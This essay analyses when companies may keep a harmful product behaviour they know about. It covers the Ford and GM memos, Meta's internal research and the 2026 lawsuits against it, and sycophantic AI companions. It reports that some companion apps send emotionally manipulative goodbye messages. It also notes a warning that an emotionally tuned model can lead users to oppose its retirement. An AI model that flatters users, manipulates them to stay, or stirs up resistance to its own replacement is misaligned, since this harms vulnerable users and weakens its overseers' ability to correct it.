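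Safer companies may also win few customers from careless ones. Jennings and Trautman report that GM's sales did not appear to fall in spring 2014, when its recalls were in the news, although GM was offering discounts at the time.

### Ford's $11 calculation

In the best-known case of a company putting a price on deaths, a 1973 Ford memo compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks with the value of the harm avoided. Many people believe the memo explains why Ford sold the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces the memo's figures.

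| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.53 million** |
| **Cost of the change to cars and light trucks** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.50 million** |

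Ford's arithmetic is right, apart from rounding the cost down to $137 million. On these figures, the change would have cost 2.8 times as much as it was worth.

The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the common story about the memo is wrong. According to the summary in Overlawyered's *Posts Tagged ‘Ford’*, the memo concerned rollovers in American cars in general, not rear-end collisions in the Pinto. It did not consider what Ford might pay in lawsuits. Ford had written it to persuade the federal safety regulator not to adopt a stricter rule, and took the value of a life from the regulator's own work. Overlawyered is a blog critical of excessive litigation, so it had reason to welcome Schwartz's findings. But the memo's title, as printed by Mother Jones, also refers to a rollover test, and 12.5 million vehicles is far more than Ford could have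 sold in a year.

The memo was not about the Pinto, so it doesn't show that Ford decided it would be cheaper to let Pinto drivers burn than to fit an $11 part. For the same reason, Schwartz's correction doesn't show that the Pinto was safe. The rule would have applied to every manufacturer, so Ford can't have opposed it out of fear that rivals would avoid the cost.

The result depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. The change breaks even at about $689,000 per death if the other figures stay the same, or about $566,000 if the value of an injury rises in proportion. US regulators now value a life at more than $10 million, which is well over $1 million in early-1970s dollars, so the same change would easily pass a cost-benefit test today.

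A company that considers only its own finances would calculate differently, because it pays for harm only if someone traces the harm to its product and makes it pay. The table below applies this reasoning to Ford's figures, as if one company had to pay both the $137.5 million for the change and any compensation. The value of an injury rises in proportion to the value of a death.

| Value of a death | Company certain to pay | 50% chance of paying | 10% chance of paying |
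|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $50 million | $25 million | $5 million |
| $1 million | $242 million | $121 million | $24 million |
| $2 million | $482 million | $241 million | $48 million |

Making the change saves the company money in only three of the nine cases. With compensation at $1 million a death, the change would pay for itself only if the company thought it had at least a 57 per cent chance of having to pay. If it thought the chance was 10 per cent, compensation would have to be nearly six times as high.

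Companies can avoid detection for a long time. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that its safety agency reviewed data on the airbags in GM's Cobalt in 2007 and again in 2010, but GM did not recall the car until 2014. Loneliness and delusions are even harder to trace to a product than deaths in a crash, because many of the people affected would have had such problems anyway.

GM once calculated what deaths would cost the company, so its memo fits the story people tell about Ford better than Ford's own memo does. Jennings and Trautman describe a 1973 analysis of fires after collisions by Edward Ivey, a low-level GM engineer. Ivey multiplied 500 deaths a year by $200,000 and spread the total over GM's cars (about 42 million, as implied by his figures), which came to $2.40 a car. He also wrote that it was "really impossible to put a value on human life".

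### Why a company might prefer not to know

In 1981 a GM lawyer came across Ivey's memo and wrote that the company would never want plaintiffs in a fuel-fire case to learn who Ivey was. In court, GM said the memo reflected only the engineer's own thinking. It lost that defence in 1998, when the lawyer's comments came out in a Florida case over a 13-year-old boy who had burned to death. The jury awarded his family $33 million. The next year a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, an award the courts later cut to about $1.2 billion. A judge concluded that GM had positioned the fuel tank to maximise profits at the expense of safety.

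A company could learn from these verdicts to write less down. Atlanta Black Star reports that some GM employees took no notes at safety meetings about the ignition switch because they thought the company's lawyers did not want any. Notes might have helped someone connect the stalls with the failed airbags.

A company can save money by not studying whether a feature is harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature has a 50 per cent chance of being harmful and that removing it would cost $40 million. If it is harmful, the company would expect to pay $20 million in damages if it had never studied the feature, but $100 million if it had found the harm and kept the feature. A company that finds harm will therefore choose the $40 million removal, so studying the feature costs it $20 million on average. Not studying it costs only $10 million. The result reverses if courts treat a company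 that avoided looking as though it had known, because not studying would then cost $50 million on average.

Zuckerberg raised this problem in an email to his senior executives on 15 September 2021, the day after the Wall Street Journal published Instagram's research on teenage girls. The New Mexico lawsuit made the email public in February 2026, and Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a repost of an article from The Verge, describes it in detail. Zuckerberg wrote that recent events had made him consider whether the company should "change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". He thought Apple had avoided criticism by not studying such problems and by treating people's behaviour as their own responsibility, and that YouTube seemed to ignore such problems deliberately. He also wrote that Meta's platforms appeared to have more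 child abuse material than others because the company reported more of it.

Apple is a poor comparison for Meta because it doesn't run a large social network, as 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* (2026) points out. But Zuckerberg's complaint was reasonable, because if the press treats every internal study as an admission of guilt, the company that studies its own faults most carefully will look the worst.

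The executives who replied did not want to stop the research. Javier Olivan, a vice president, called trying to understand the problems "the responsible thing to do", but suggested limiting research to issues with a clear correlation to the use of Meta's products. That rule would make new harms hard to discover, because a company has to study a problem before it can find a correlation. Guy Rosen, who ran integrity work, set out options ranging from centralising research on sensitive topics, partly to control who could see it, to disbanding the teams and hiring outsiders when necessary. The executives chose centralisation. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected to announcing the change after his testimony to Congress because it would look as though he had been hiding something, so Meta announced it beforehand.

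Hughes and Swift (2026), in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*, say the question was whether Meta should stop researching mental health harms altogether. The quoted email is less definite, and Meta did continue the research. Its report on teenagers' problematic use of Instagram dates from August 2022, nearly a year after the email. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company was proud of its research and used it to improve its products.

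Sattizahn says the research that continued was less candid because, after the 2021 leak, lawyers edited the results of nearly every report Sattizahn published at Meta, blocked some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data, and limited which colleagues could see the findings. Sattizahn also alleges that Meta deleted evidence that a child under 13 was sexually harmed in virtual reality. Meta denies that its lawyers edit results. It says privacy law requires it to delete data collected from young children without a parent's consent, and that it has approved nearly 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn replies that the mother had consented, and that the number of studies means little if lawyers designed them to avoid finding harm.

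Six current and former Meta researchers allege in sworn declarations that the company's lawyers controlled what researchers could learn and whom they could tell. They also supplied thousands of pages of documents. If they are right, the lawyers were deliberately creating the kind of divided knowledge that had arisen at GM by accident.

### Uncertainty, missing fixes and plain mistakes

Some companies may leave a harm in place because they don't know whether it is real. Facebook's well-being team found in one study that people used Facebook when they were already lonely, rather than becoming lonely because of it. But independent researchers found that people who deactivated their accounts became happier and less anxious, as Abril reports. A manager who had read both could reasonably have been unsure. A company that is really unsure should want a better study, so this excuse becomes weaker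 if the company cancels the research or narrows the question.

A company may also know about a harm but have no good way to remove it. Documents that Sattizahn and colleagues gave the US Senate suggested that as many as 80 to 90 per cent of users in some of Meta's virtual rooms were under ten, although Meta said its headsets were for children aged ten and over. Sattizahn suggests verifying the age of anyone who opens an adult account, but admits that this would not stop parents from sharing their headsets with a child. Checking users' faces or movements might prevent this, but Meta doubted that it could handle such data lawfully, and it knew the public did not trust it to. These obstacles are real, but Sattizahn says there was also a commercial one: a research director had explained that accurate ages would probably force Meta to remove many accounts.

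This excuse is easier to reject when someone else already sells the fix. GM's Corvair, which went on sale in 1959, had a rear suspension that could make drivers lose control. According to Jennings and Trautman, an accessory company almost immediately began selling kits to stabilise the car. GM corrected the problem in its 1964 and 1965 models, but it did not recall the older cars or tell their owners.

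GM may have left the Cobalt's defect in place by mistake, without weighing safety against money. According to DBusiness, Barra said the inquiry had found no evidence that any employee made such a trade-off. Representative Tim Murphy suggested that Valukas could have subtitled the report "Don't Assume Malfeasance When Incompetence Will Do", but still wondered whether GM's staff had withheld information in earlier lawsuits.

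GM's engineers did consider cost. The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014) reports that in 2005 GM turned down changes to the switch as "not an acceptable business case". When it adopted the same changes two years later, they cost less than a dollar a car and $400,000 for new tooling. But by Valukas's account, the engineers made their mistake about safety before they considered cost.

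The sums support Valukas's account. At those prices, fitting the better switch to all 2.6 million cars GM eventually recalled would have cost about $3 million. GM later forfeited $900 million to settle criminal charges, on top of compensation. A company that foresaw such a penalty would have kept the old switch only if it thought its chance of being caught was below one in 300, so GM probably wasn't weighing the deaths at all.

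GM's mistake in treating stalling as an inconvenience is still hard to excuse. In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the Center for Auto Safety objects that stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls, and that GM had once fought and lost a court case over whether a loss of power on the road was a safety defect. GM's own lawyers could have told the engineers that stalling was a safety problem.

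## Can keeping a harmful behaviour in place be justified?

Companies that keep a harmful behaviour can offer better reasons than revenue. Many users may enjoy it, some may depend on it, and the evidence against it may be poor. These reasons have some force, but most of them support limiting the behaviour or withdrawing it slowly rather than leaving it alone.

### Small benefits for many people

The simplest defence is that most users benefit from the behaviour, few are harmed, and enough small benefits can outweigh a few grave harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot's flattering manner gives ten million people a small benefit of one unit each per year and triggers a mental health crisis in a thousand of them. If each crisis does 5,000 units of harm, the manner does 10 million units of good and 5 million of harm. By this reasoning, keeping it is justified as long as each crisis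 does less than 10,000 units of harm.

Many philosophers deny that small benefits add up in this way. Dougherty, in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, discusses an example from T. M. Scanlon in which a rescuer can help one person only by turning off the power, which would make billions of people miss the climax of the World Cup final. Most people think the rescuer should turn it off. Partial aggregation, which Francis (2024) examines in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, explains why. On this view, many somewhat less serious harms can outweigh a serious one, but no number of trivial harms can. If missing out on flattery is trivial compared with a psychotic episode, the ten million benefits cannot outweigh the thousand crises.

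However, that principle seems to forbid almost everything when applied to risk. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, points out that nearly all ordinary activity puts someone at risk of serious harm for small benefits to others, so refusing such trades would rule out all action. For instance, people drive to concerts, although some drivers will kill someone on the way.

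Contractualists, who think an action must be justifiable to each person it affects, could answer by asking what each person stood to gain or lose beforehand, when nobody knew who would be unlucky. If all ten million users run the same 1 in 10,000 risk, each can expect to lose half a unit and gain a whole one, so each has a reason to accept the manner. But looking only at each person's risk can give strange results. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* describes a choice between a hazard that will cost one known man his leg and one that gives forty million Californians a small risk of death. If exactly one Californian will die, this approach favours letting that person die to save the man's leg.

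A more practical problem is that the chatbot company's users probably don't run equal risks. If all the crises occur among 100,000 people who are prone to delusions, each of them has a 1 in 100 chance of a crisis and can expect to lose 50 units for every one they gain. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace risks, advises in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* considering the individual risk to hypothetical people at greatest risk. By that standard, the company can justify the chatbot's manner to the other 9.9 million users but not to the vulnerable ones, whose risk is far above the average. That is a reason to treat the two groups differently if it can tell them apart.

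### Adults who want a flattering companion

One argument for keeping a flattering AI companion is that adults may take risks with their own well-being, and the flattery mostly affects the person who chooses it. A company that removes it is therefore making a decision that belongs to its users. Some users said much the same when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes one who compared the company to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". The 1,482 posts in the study came from only 381 accounts, so they show what the protesters thought but not how many users agreed.

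Companion apps also help some people. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, students who treated Replika as a friend commonly reported less anxiety and feeling socially supported. Julian De Freitas, a Harvard business professor who studies companion apps, told Boles for *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient.

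But consent only covers risks the user knew about and was free to refuse. People who were given a sycophantic model by default, and could not see what the company knew, consented to very little. Companies can also create the demand they say they are respecting. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), many companion apps answered users' goodbyes with emotionally manipulative messages, which sometimes increased engagement after the goodbye as much as 14-fold. Staying after such a message is poor evidence that the user wanted to stay.

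*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. A company should be careful with this idea, because it could use it to dismiss any complaint as a symptom of attachment. A fairer test is whether people still choose the flattering version when it is off by default, they have read about the risk, and they can easily leave.

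That test supports an optional setting for adults. It doesn't justify behaviour that harms people who never use the product, such as those whose faces appear in fake sexual images, and it doesn't extend to children. China's rules on humanlike AI, in force since July 2026, distinguish by age, forbidding companies to offer minors virtual partners or relatives, according to 凤凰网's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a Chinese news feature.

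### What removal does to attached users

A company may have let people become attached to a behaviour before discovering that it was harmful. If the company then removes the behaviour suddenly, it hurts some of the people it was trying to protect. There is fairly good evidence that sudden changes upset users, but much less about how many are affected or for how long.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 posts from Replika forums before and after the app removed erotic chat in February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from only 4 (0.13 per cent) to 63 (0.65 per cent). Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, so after the removal far more posts mentioned refunds than mental health problems.

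A later study by De Freitas's team, described by Boles, compared that change with OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 per cent on the ChatGPT forum. OpenAI, unlike Replika, had announced its change beforehand, which may have softened the reaction. But Replika is a more intimate product, so the comparison can't show how much the notice helped.

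The broadest study is *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 30 cases in which a company changed or ended an AI companion, and analyses seven million Reddit posts and comments surrounding 19 of them. After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10 per cent. The estimated rise for suicidal feelings was 11.5 per cent, but this estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no change.

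The distress also depended on how the company made the change. When the company gave no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old model for a time, the odds that a post expressed loneliness rose 49 per cent more than when it gave such help. This gap shrank by about 4 per cent a day, so it would have closed in about a week and a half. Companies gave no such help in 22 of the 30 cases. The researchers mostly chose changes that had drawn complaints, so they may overstate the effect of a typical change, and a gloomy post does not establish that its writer had a clinical condition. Still, by giving such help, companies could probably have avoided some of this distress without keeping the behaviour.

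An experiment suggests that ordinary users may benefit from a break. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group's loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation relative to the one-day group's, and was still lower two weeks later. Their mood and general well-being didn't change detectably. However, most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work, and all had agreed to give it up for $40 a week, which someone who considered a chatbot their spouse would probably not have done.

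Keeping a companion chatbot available may also harm attached users slowly. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, partly because these users had less contact with other people. Nearly two-thirds did not answer the second survey, and unhappy people may use companions for longer, so the findings don't prove that the chatbots caused the lower well-being.

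One problem with the argument from attachment is that a company's excuse for keeping the behaviour grows stronger the longer it stays in place, because more people become attached. A company can avoid this by immediately closing the feature to new users and giving existing users time to leave, as Replika's cut-off date partly did.

Researchers disagree about how much of the old product those users should keep. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 320 users of companion apps imagined what would happen after an update. Those who imagined their companion turning cold rated how much they would mourn it at 51 on a 100-point scale, but at only 39 if they could return to the old version. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), however, reports that people who thought a change was reversible got stuck in repeated attempts to fix their companion,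 while those who ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure. Both findings can be right if the option to return eases the immediate shock but delays acceptance. A company could set a final date for the old version and let users choose when to leave before then.

China's new rules led two companies to withdraw custom AI companions at different speeds. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that on 15 July 2026, Alibaba's Qwen closed its companions immediately, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move theirs to a sister app. Doubao's users grieved too, so notice doesn't prevent all distress.

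People with delusions may be in the most danger from a chatbot that agrees with them, but *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* warns that they may also be at greater risk when the chatbot disappears. A company should stop it from endorsing their delusions, keep the service available to them, and direct them to human help.

### Weak evidence and worse rivals

Some companies argue that they shouldn't give up a definite benefit to prevent a harm that nobody has proved. The evidence is limited. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies that did not show either true psychological attachment to chatbots or a distinct addiction to them. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* likewise finds that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companions as a clinical disorder.

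But a company must apply the same standard of evidence to both sides of the argument. Much of the evidence that removing a harmful behaviour hurts people comes from forum posts. If a company demands a controlled trial before it accepts that flattery is harmful, it can't rely on Reddit posts to show that removing flattery is worse.

Another defence is that users would otherwise move to a product with fewer safeguards. Some do. One woman interviewed by Sixth Tone had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a Doubao chatbot modelled on her former boyfriend. After the shutdown she paid to recreate him on another platform, but it never felt the same. Such accounts don't show how many people switch or whether they fare worse.

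For removal to backfire, many users would also have to switch. If the company in the example removed the flattering manner, and 30 per cent of the people who would have had a crisis moved to a rival twice as dangerous, the number of crises would fall from 1,000 to 600. The number would rise only if more than half of them moved.

### Every product carries some risk

No product is perfectly safe, and a society that banned every risk would have no cars or ladders. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* calls the risk of harm "an inescapable aspect of life" that people must balance against the benefits they would lose by avoiding it. This is a good reason not to demand zero risk, but it doesn't show that a company has reduced a particular risk as far as it should.

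British safety law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the definition from a 1949 case about a coal mine. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and is excused only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit calculation like Ford's, which rules out a safety measure that costs even slightly more than it saves. HSE does not define "gross", so we will suppose that it means more than three to one. We will also suppose that users' lost enjoyment counts as part of the sacrifice.

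The table applies this to the flattering chatbot, with more invented numbers. When users get a warning and an off switch, 10 per cent turn the flattering manner off, including 30 per cent of those who would have had a crisis. Under-18s are 5 per cent of users but have 20 per cent of the crises. A targeted fix, which stops the chatbot from flattering people who show signs of delusion, prevents 90 per cent of crises and loses 5 per cent of the benefit. In the opt-in version, three million informed adults choose the flattering manner and face the original 1 in 10,000 risk.

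| Version | Benefit (million units) | Crises a year | Harm (million units) | Benefit per unit of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As discovered | 10.0 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Warning and off switch | 9.0 | 700 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Adults only | 9.5 | 800 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Opt-in for informed adults | 3.0 | 300 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Targeted fix | 9.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 19.0 |
| Adults only, with targeted fix | 9.0 | 80 | 0.4 | 22.6 |

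If the company could only keep the manner as it was or scrap it, the ALARP rule would require scrapping it, because losing two units of benefit to avoid one of harm isn't grossly disproportionate. With the targeted fix in place, scrapping what remains would lose 19 units of benefit for each unit of harm averted, so the company could keep it. The fix loses half a million units of benefit and averts 4.5 million units of harm. It would be worth adopting even if the company thought there was only a 12 per cent chance that flattery was causing the crises.

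Age matters even without the ALARP rule, because the manner does under-18s more harm than good. They gain half a million units and lose a million. Making the manner opt-in leaves the ratio of benefit to harm unchanged, but adults who then have a crisis have less to complain of, because they accepted a risk they understood. Opting in helps people less if they don't know they are prone to delusions, so the company would still need the targeted fix.

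### What changes when a company finds out?

Once a company discovers a harmful behaviour in its released system, it knows about a risk that its users still don't, so any consent they gave earlier no longer covers that risk. The company can also now warn users or look for a fix, so each further month of silence is a decision, even if nobody formally discusses it.

Many philosophers think it is worse to intend a harm than to foresee it as a side effect. Under the traditional doctrine of double effect, a doctor may give a dying patient a painkiller that could shorten the patient's life if the aim is to relieve pain, the death is not the means of relieving it, and the relief is important enough to justify the risk. A chatbot company doesn't want its users to become delusional, so it acts less wickedly than someone who sets out to make people delusional.

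The doctrine gives the company only a limited defence, though. A doctor could not justify using the dangerous drug if a safer one would relieve the pain equally well. A quarter's growth is also a much weaker reason for accepting harm than relieving a dying person's pain.

Sometimes the harm is also closer to a means than to a side effect. A social network earns advertising revenue from the hours teenagers spend scrolling late at night instead of sleeping, so it can't easily call their lost sleep incidental. If teenagers stopped doing this, the company would lose some of the usage it had been trying to gain. By contrast, a company whose chatbot causes delusions would be relieved if the delusions stopped, and would lose only a few long conversations.

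### Is it worse to know than not to look?

Suppose one firm studies its chatbot, finds the thousand crises and keeps the flattering manner. A rival suspects the same problem, cancels its study and keeps the manner too. The rival may be no better than the first firm, though the first looks more callous because it knew the number. If the rival would have kept the manner whatever the study showed, it was just as willing to hurt people, and it also gave up the chance to find a targeted fix.

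The rival may instead have cancelled the study because it knew it would feel obliged to act on a bad result. That suggests more conscience than the first firm had, but the rival still left users exposed to a risk it could have measured.

Blaming companies simply for knowing about a harm would give the rival the advantage that Zuckerberg thought Apple had gained by not studying social harms. The first firm should instead get credit for studying the harm and blame for what it did next. The rival should be judged as though it had seen what an affordable study would have shown. The two firms should then be blamed about equally, and both more than a firm that studied the harm and acted on what it found.

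No company can study every possible harm, so this standard has to depend on how strong the suspicion was, how serious the harm might be and how much the study would have cost. A company that ignores one odd complaint is in a different position from one that stops a study after seeing early results it dislikes.

### When is it defensible to keep the behaviour for a while?

Temporary retention is easiest to defend when all of these conditions hold:

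- The company has evidence that sudden removal would endanger people, beyond complaints from customers who will miss the feature.
- It has already adopted every fix that reduces the harm at a reasonable cost.
- New users and children can't get the behaviour.
- Existing users have a plain account of the harm, and can leave easily and take their conversations with them.
- Someone outside the growth team counts the serious cases and can end the behaviour early.
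- The company has announced a final date and doesn't extend it because usage is holding up.

Even then, the delay does harm. Suppose the targeted fix in the example doesn't work and the company decides to scrap the manner. Keeping it for adults for another three months would mean about 200 more crises. Leaving aside the small pleasures of flattery, a gradual ending is justified only if an overnight one would itself cause at least 200 more crises than a gradual one. With a one-month ending, the threshold would be about 67.

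## How does the law treat a company that knew?

US law has no general rule against selling a product while knowing it does some harm. A company's knowledge matters because it helps prove particular legal claims, some of which depend on it much more than others. In 2026, two juries and a judge ruled against Meta after seeing some of its internal research, and Meta then settled with nearly every state. OpenAI faces similar claims about ChatGPT.

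### What knowledge helps to prove

| Claim | What the claimant must show about knowledge | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company knew or should have known of the risk | Compensation |
| Failure to warn | It knew or should have known of a danger that users did not | Compensation |
| Punitive damages | It consciously disregarded people's safety | An extra sum, as punishment |
| Consumer deception | Varies by state, but often that it knew or should have known its statements were misleading | Penalties and court orders |
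| Public nuisance | Varies, and sometimes nothing | An order to end the nuisance, sometimes with money to repair the harm |

In a negligence case, the claimant must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused them harm. Under a formula from a 1947 judgment by the US judge Learned Hand, leaving out a precaution is negligent if it would cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. What a company knows affects its estimate of that probability. Suppose a fix would cost $2 million and the harm would cost users $50 million. A company that reasonably puts the probability at 1 per cent expects a loss of $500,000, so it may leave the product alone. If its own study then raises the estimate to 10 per cent, the expected loss is $5 million and it should make the fix. Juries rarely do this calculation, but a company's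 research is good evidence of how likely it thought the harm was.

A company can be liable for failing to warn even if it had good reason to keep the feature, because a warning usually costs much less than a redesign. But the claimant generally has to show that a proper warning would have made a difference, which is hard when the user was a nine-year-old who would not have read it.

Punitive damages require stronger proof than ordinary damages. In California, the claimant needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. When the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. If only a junior research team knew of the harmful behaviour, the claimant may therefore be able to recover ordinary damages but not punitive ones. A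 memo recording the chief executive's approval could support both.

In a deception case, the claimant compares what the company told the public with what its staff knew, so internal research is particularly damaging to the company. A reassuring statement can be misleading if it leaves out the company's own worrying results, even if scientists still disagree about whether the product makes people ill. New Mexico's law covers misleading statements that a company makes "knowingly", and courts there have interpreted this to include statements the company would have known were misleading if it had taken reasonable care.

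### How internal research reaches a jury

Before a US trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, in a process called discovery. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, notes that the states suing Meta relied heavily on internal research and communications obtained this way. Courts normally restrict second-hand statements, but federal rules let claimants use employees' statements about their own work as evidence against the company. A jury may therefore see an employee's slide even if that employee never testifies.

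Attorney-client privilege lets companies withhold confidential communications with their lawyers about legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts, and a company cannot make a study secret just by copying a lawyer into the email. At the hearing on Meta's settlement with the states, the federal judge raised concerns about how the company was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

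The federal rules of evidence protect a company more when it fixes a product than when it studies one. A claimant can't use a later fix to prove that the earlier version was defective or that the company was negligent, though they may use it to show that a fix was possible if the company denies this. The rule exists so that companies won't put off repairs for fear that the repairs will be used against them in court. No equivalent rule protects a study that finds a problem, so Mark Zuckerberg's complaint about the risks of doing research has some basis in law.

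### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that KGM began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and testified that addiction to social media had worsened her mental health problems. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, holding Meta responsible for 70 per cent, and another $3 million in punitive damages, including $2.1 million against Meta. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

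The jury found that both companies knew their platforms were dangerous, or likely to be, when minors used them, and had not given adequate warning. It also found that they had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Juries don't give reasons, so we can't tell which documents persuaded this one. Two of the 12 jurors consistently sided with the companies, but each claim needed the agreement of only nine.

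Meta blamed KGM's turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. But KGM only had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm. YouTube pointed out that she had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos. That is a good defence of Shorts, but she had used YouTube for years before Shorts launched in 2020.

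Under the jury's verdict, Meta owes $4.2 million, which is about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion, as reported by India Currents. Meta faces a larger risk from the thousands of similar cases awaiting trial, since a thousand awards of that size would total $4.2 billion. The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta and Google are both appealing, according to KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

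### New Mexico's two decisions

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. To count the violations, jurors had to decide how many under-18s in the state would not have used the platform if Meta had properly informed them of the risks. They settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. For comparison, Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024. The penalty depended on what Meta had failed to tell teenagers, not on how badly each one had suffered. According to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*, Meta said it would appeal and that it had been clear about the difficulty of removing harmful content.

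Judge Biedscheid alone decided the second phase, on public nuisance. In August the judge found that Meta had created a nuisance under both the statute and common law. Only the statute requires knowledge, so the order could survive an appeal even if a higher court found that the state had not proved what Meta knew.

The judge applied Meta's analogy of a polluting factory in detail. The platforms are the factory, the posts and advertisements are its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation are its pollution. The pollution is a public matter because it spreads beyond the site, and schools, hospitals and the police have to deal with it. A court can make the owner repair existing damage, but it can't take over production or charge the owner for illnesses that the smoke did not cause. This reasoning explains much of what the judge granted and refused.

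| Subject | Ordered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing harm | $567 million to spend over five years, including $420 million for treatment | A 15-year plan and new clinics |
| Compulsive use | A limit of 90 hours a month for under-18s, fewer notifications, hidden like counts | Changes to autoplay and endless scroll |
| Sexual exploitation | A ban on adults after one offence, human review of reports within 48 hours | An end to encrypted messages on Facebook |
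| Meta's AI chatbots | No romantic or sexualised conversations with under-18s | – |
| Age checks | Proof of age from suspected under-13s, with deletion after 30 days without it | Compulsory identity documents or court rulings on age |
| Warnings | A safety banner at least weekly for under-18s and monthly for adults | – |
| Ranking algorithms | – | All changes |
| Oversight | Public reports every six months | An independent monitor |

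The judge ruled that the other hardships in many New Mexico children's lives were no defence, because a defendant is liable for the harm it causes even if the injured person was already vulnerable. But the judge reduced the fund to account for other platforms' share of the harm. Including the jury's penalties, Meta owes $942 million. The company has said it will appeal. If it does and posts a bond, the five-year period for the product changes will pause until the appeal ends.

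The time limit is looser than it sounds, because 90 hours a month is about three hours a day.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. If a teenager sees a cruel comment on Instagram, the teenager generally cannot sue Meta as though Meta had written it, so claimants have increasingly sued over the platform's design instead. The Los Angeles jurors, for example, had to disregard the content KGM had watched and read.

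The First Judicial District Court drew the same distinction by asking whether the duty Meta had allegedly broken came from its role as a publisher. It relied partly on *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 federal appeal ruling about a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The claimants said the app encouraged dangerous behaviour, and the appeal court held that Section 230 did not protect Snap from the predictable consequences of its own design. New Mexico's claim was also about features Meta had built, so the judge allowed it.

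Section 230 also affected the judge's choice of remedies. The court could restrict notifications and like counts because they have little to do with what a post contains. But autoplay, endless scroll and ranking determine how posts reach users, and the judge thought that ordering changes to them could violate Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Such changes could also put Meta at a disadvantage to competitors, so the judge instead required Meta to explain the risks to users.

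Explanations are a weak remedy for features the judge had just called "irresistibly compelling" for many people. The ruling may also be vulnerable on appeal. If changing the ranking would interfere with Meta's role as a publisher, Meta can argue that holding it liable for the ranking would too. The state could answer that the two differ because a company can pay for the harm a design causes without a judge deciding how it should display posts.

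### Meta's settlement with the states

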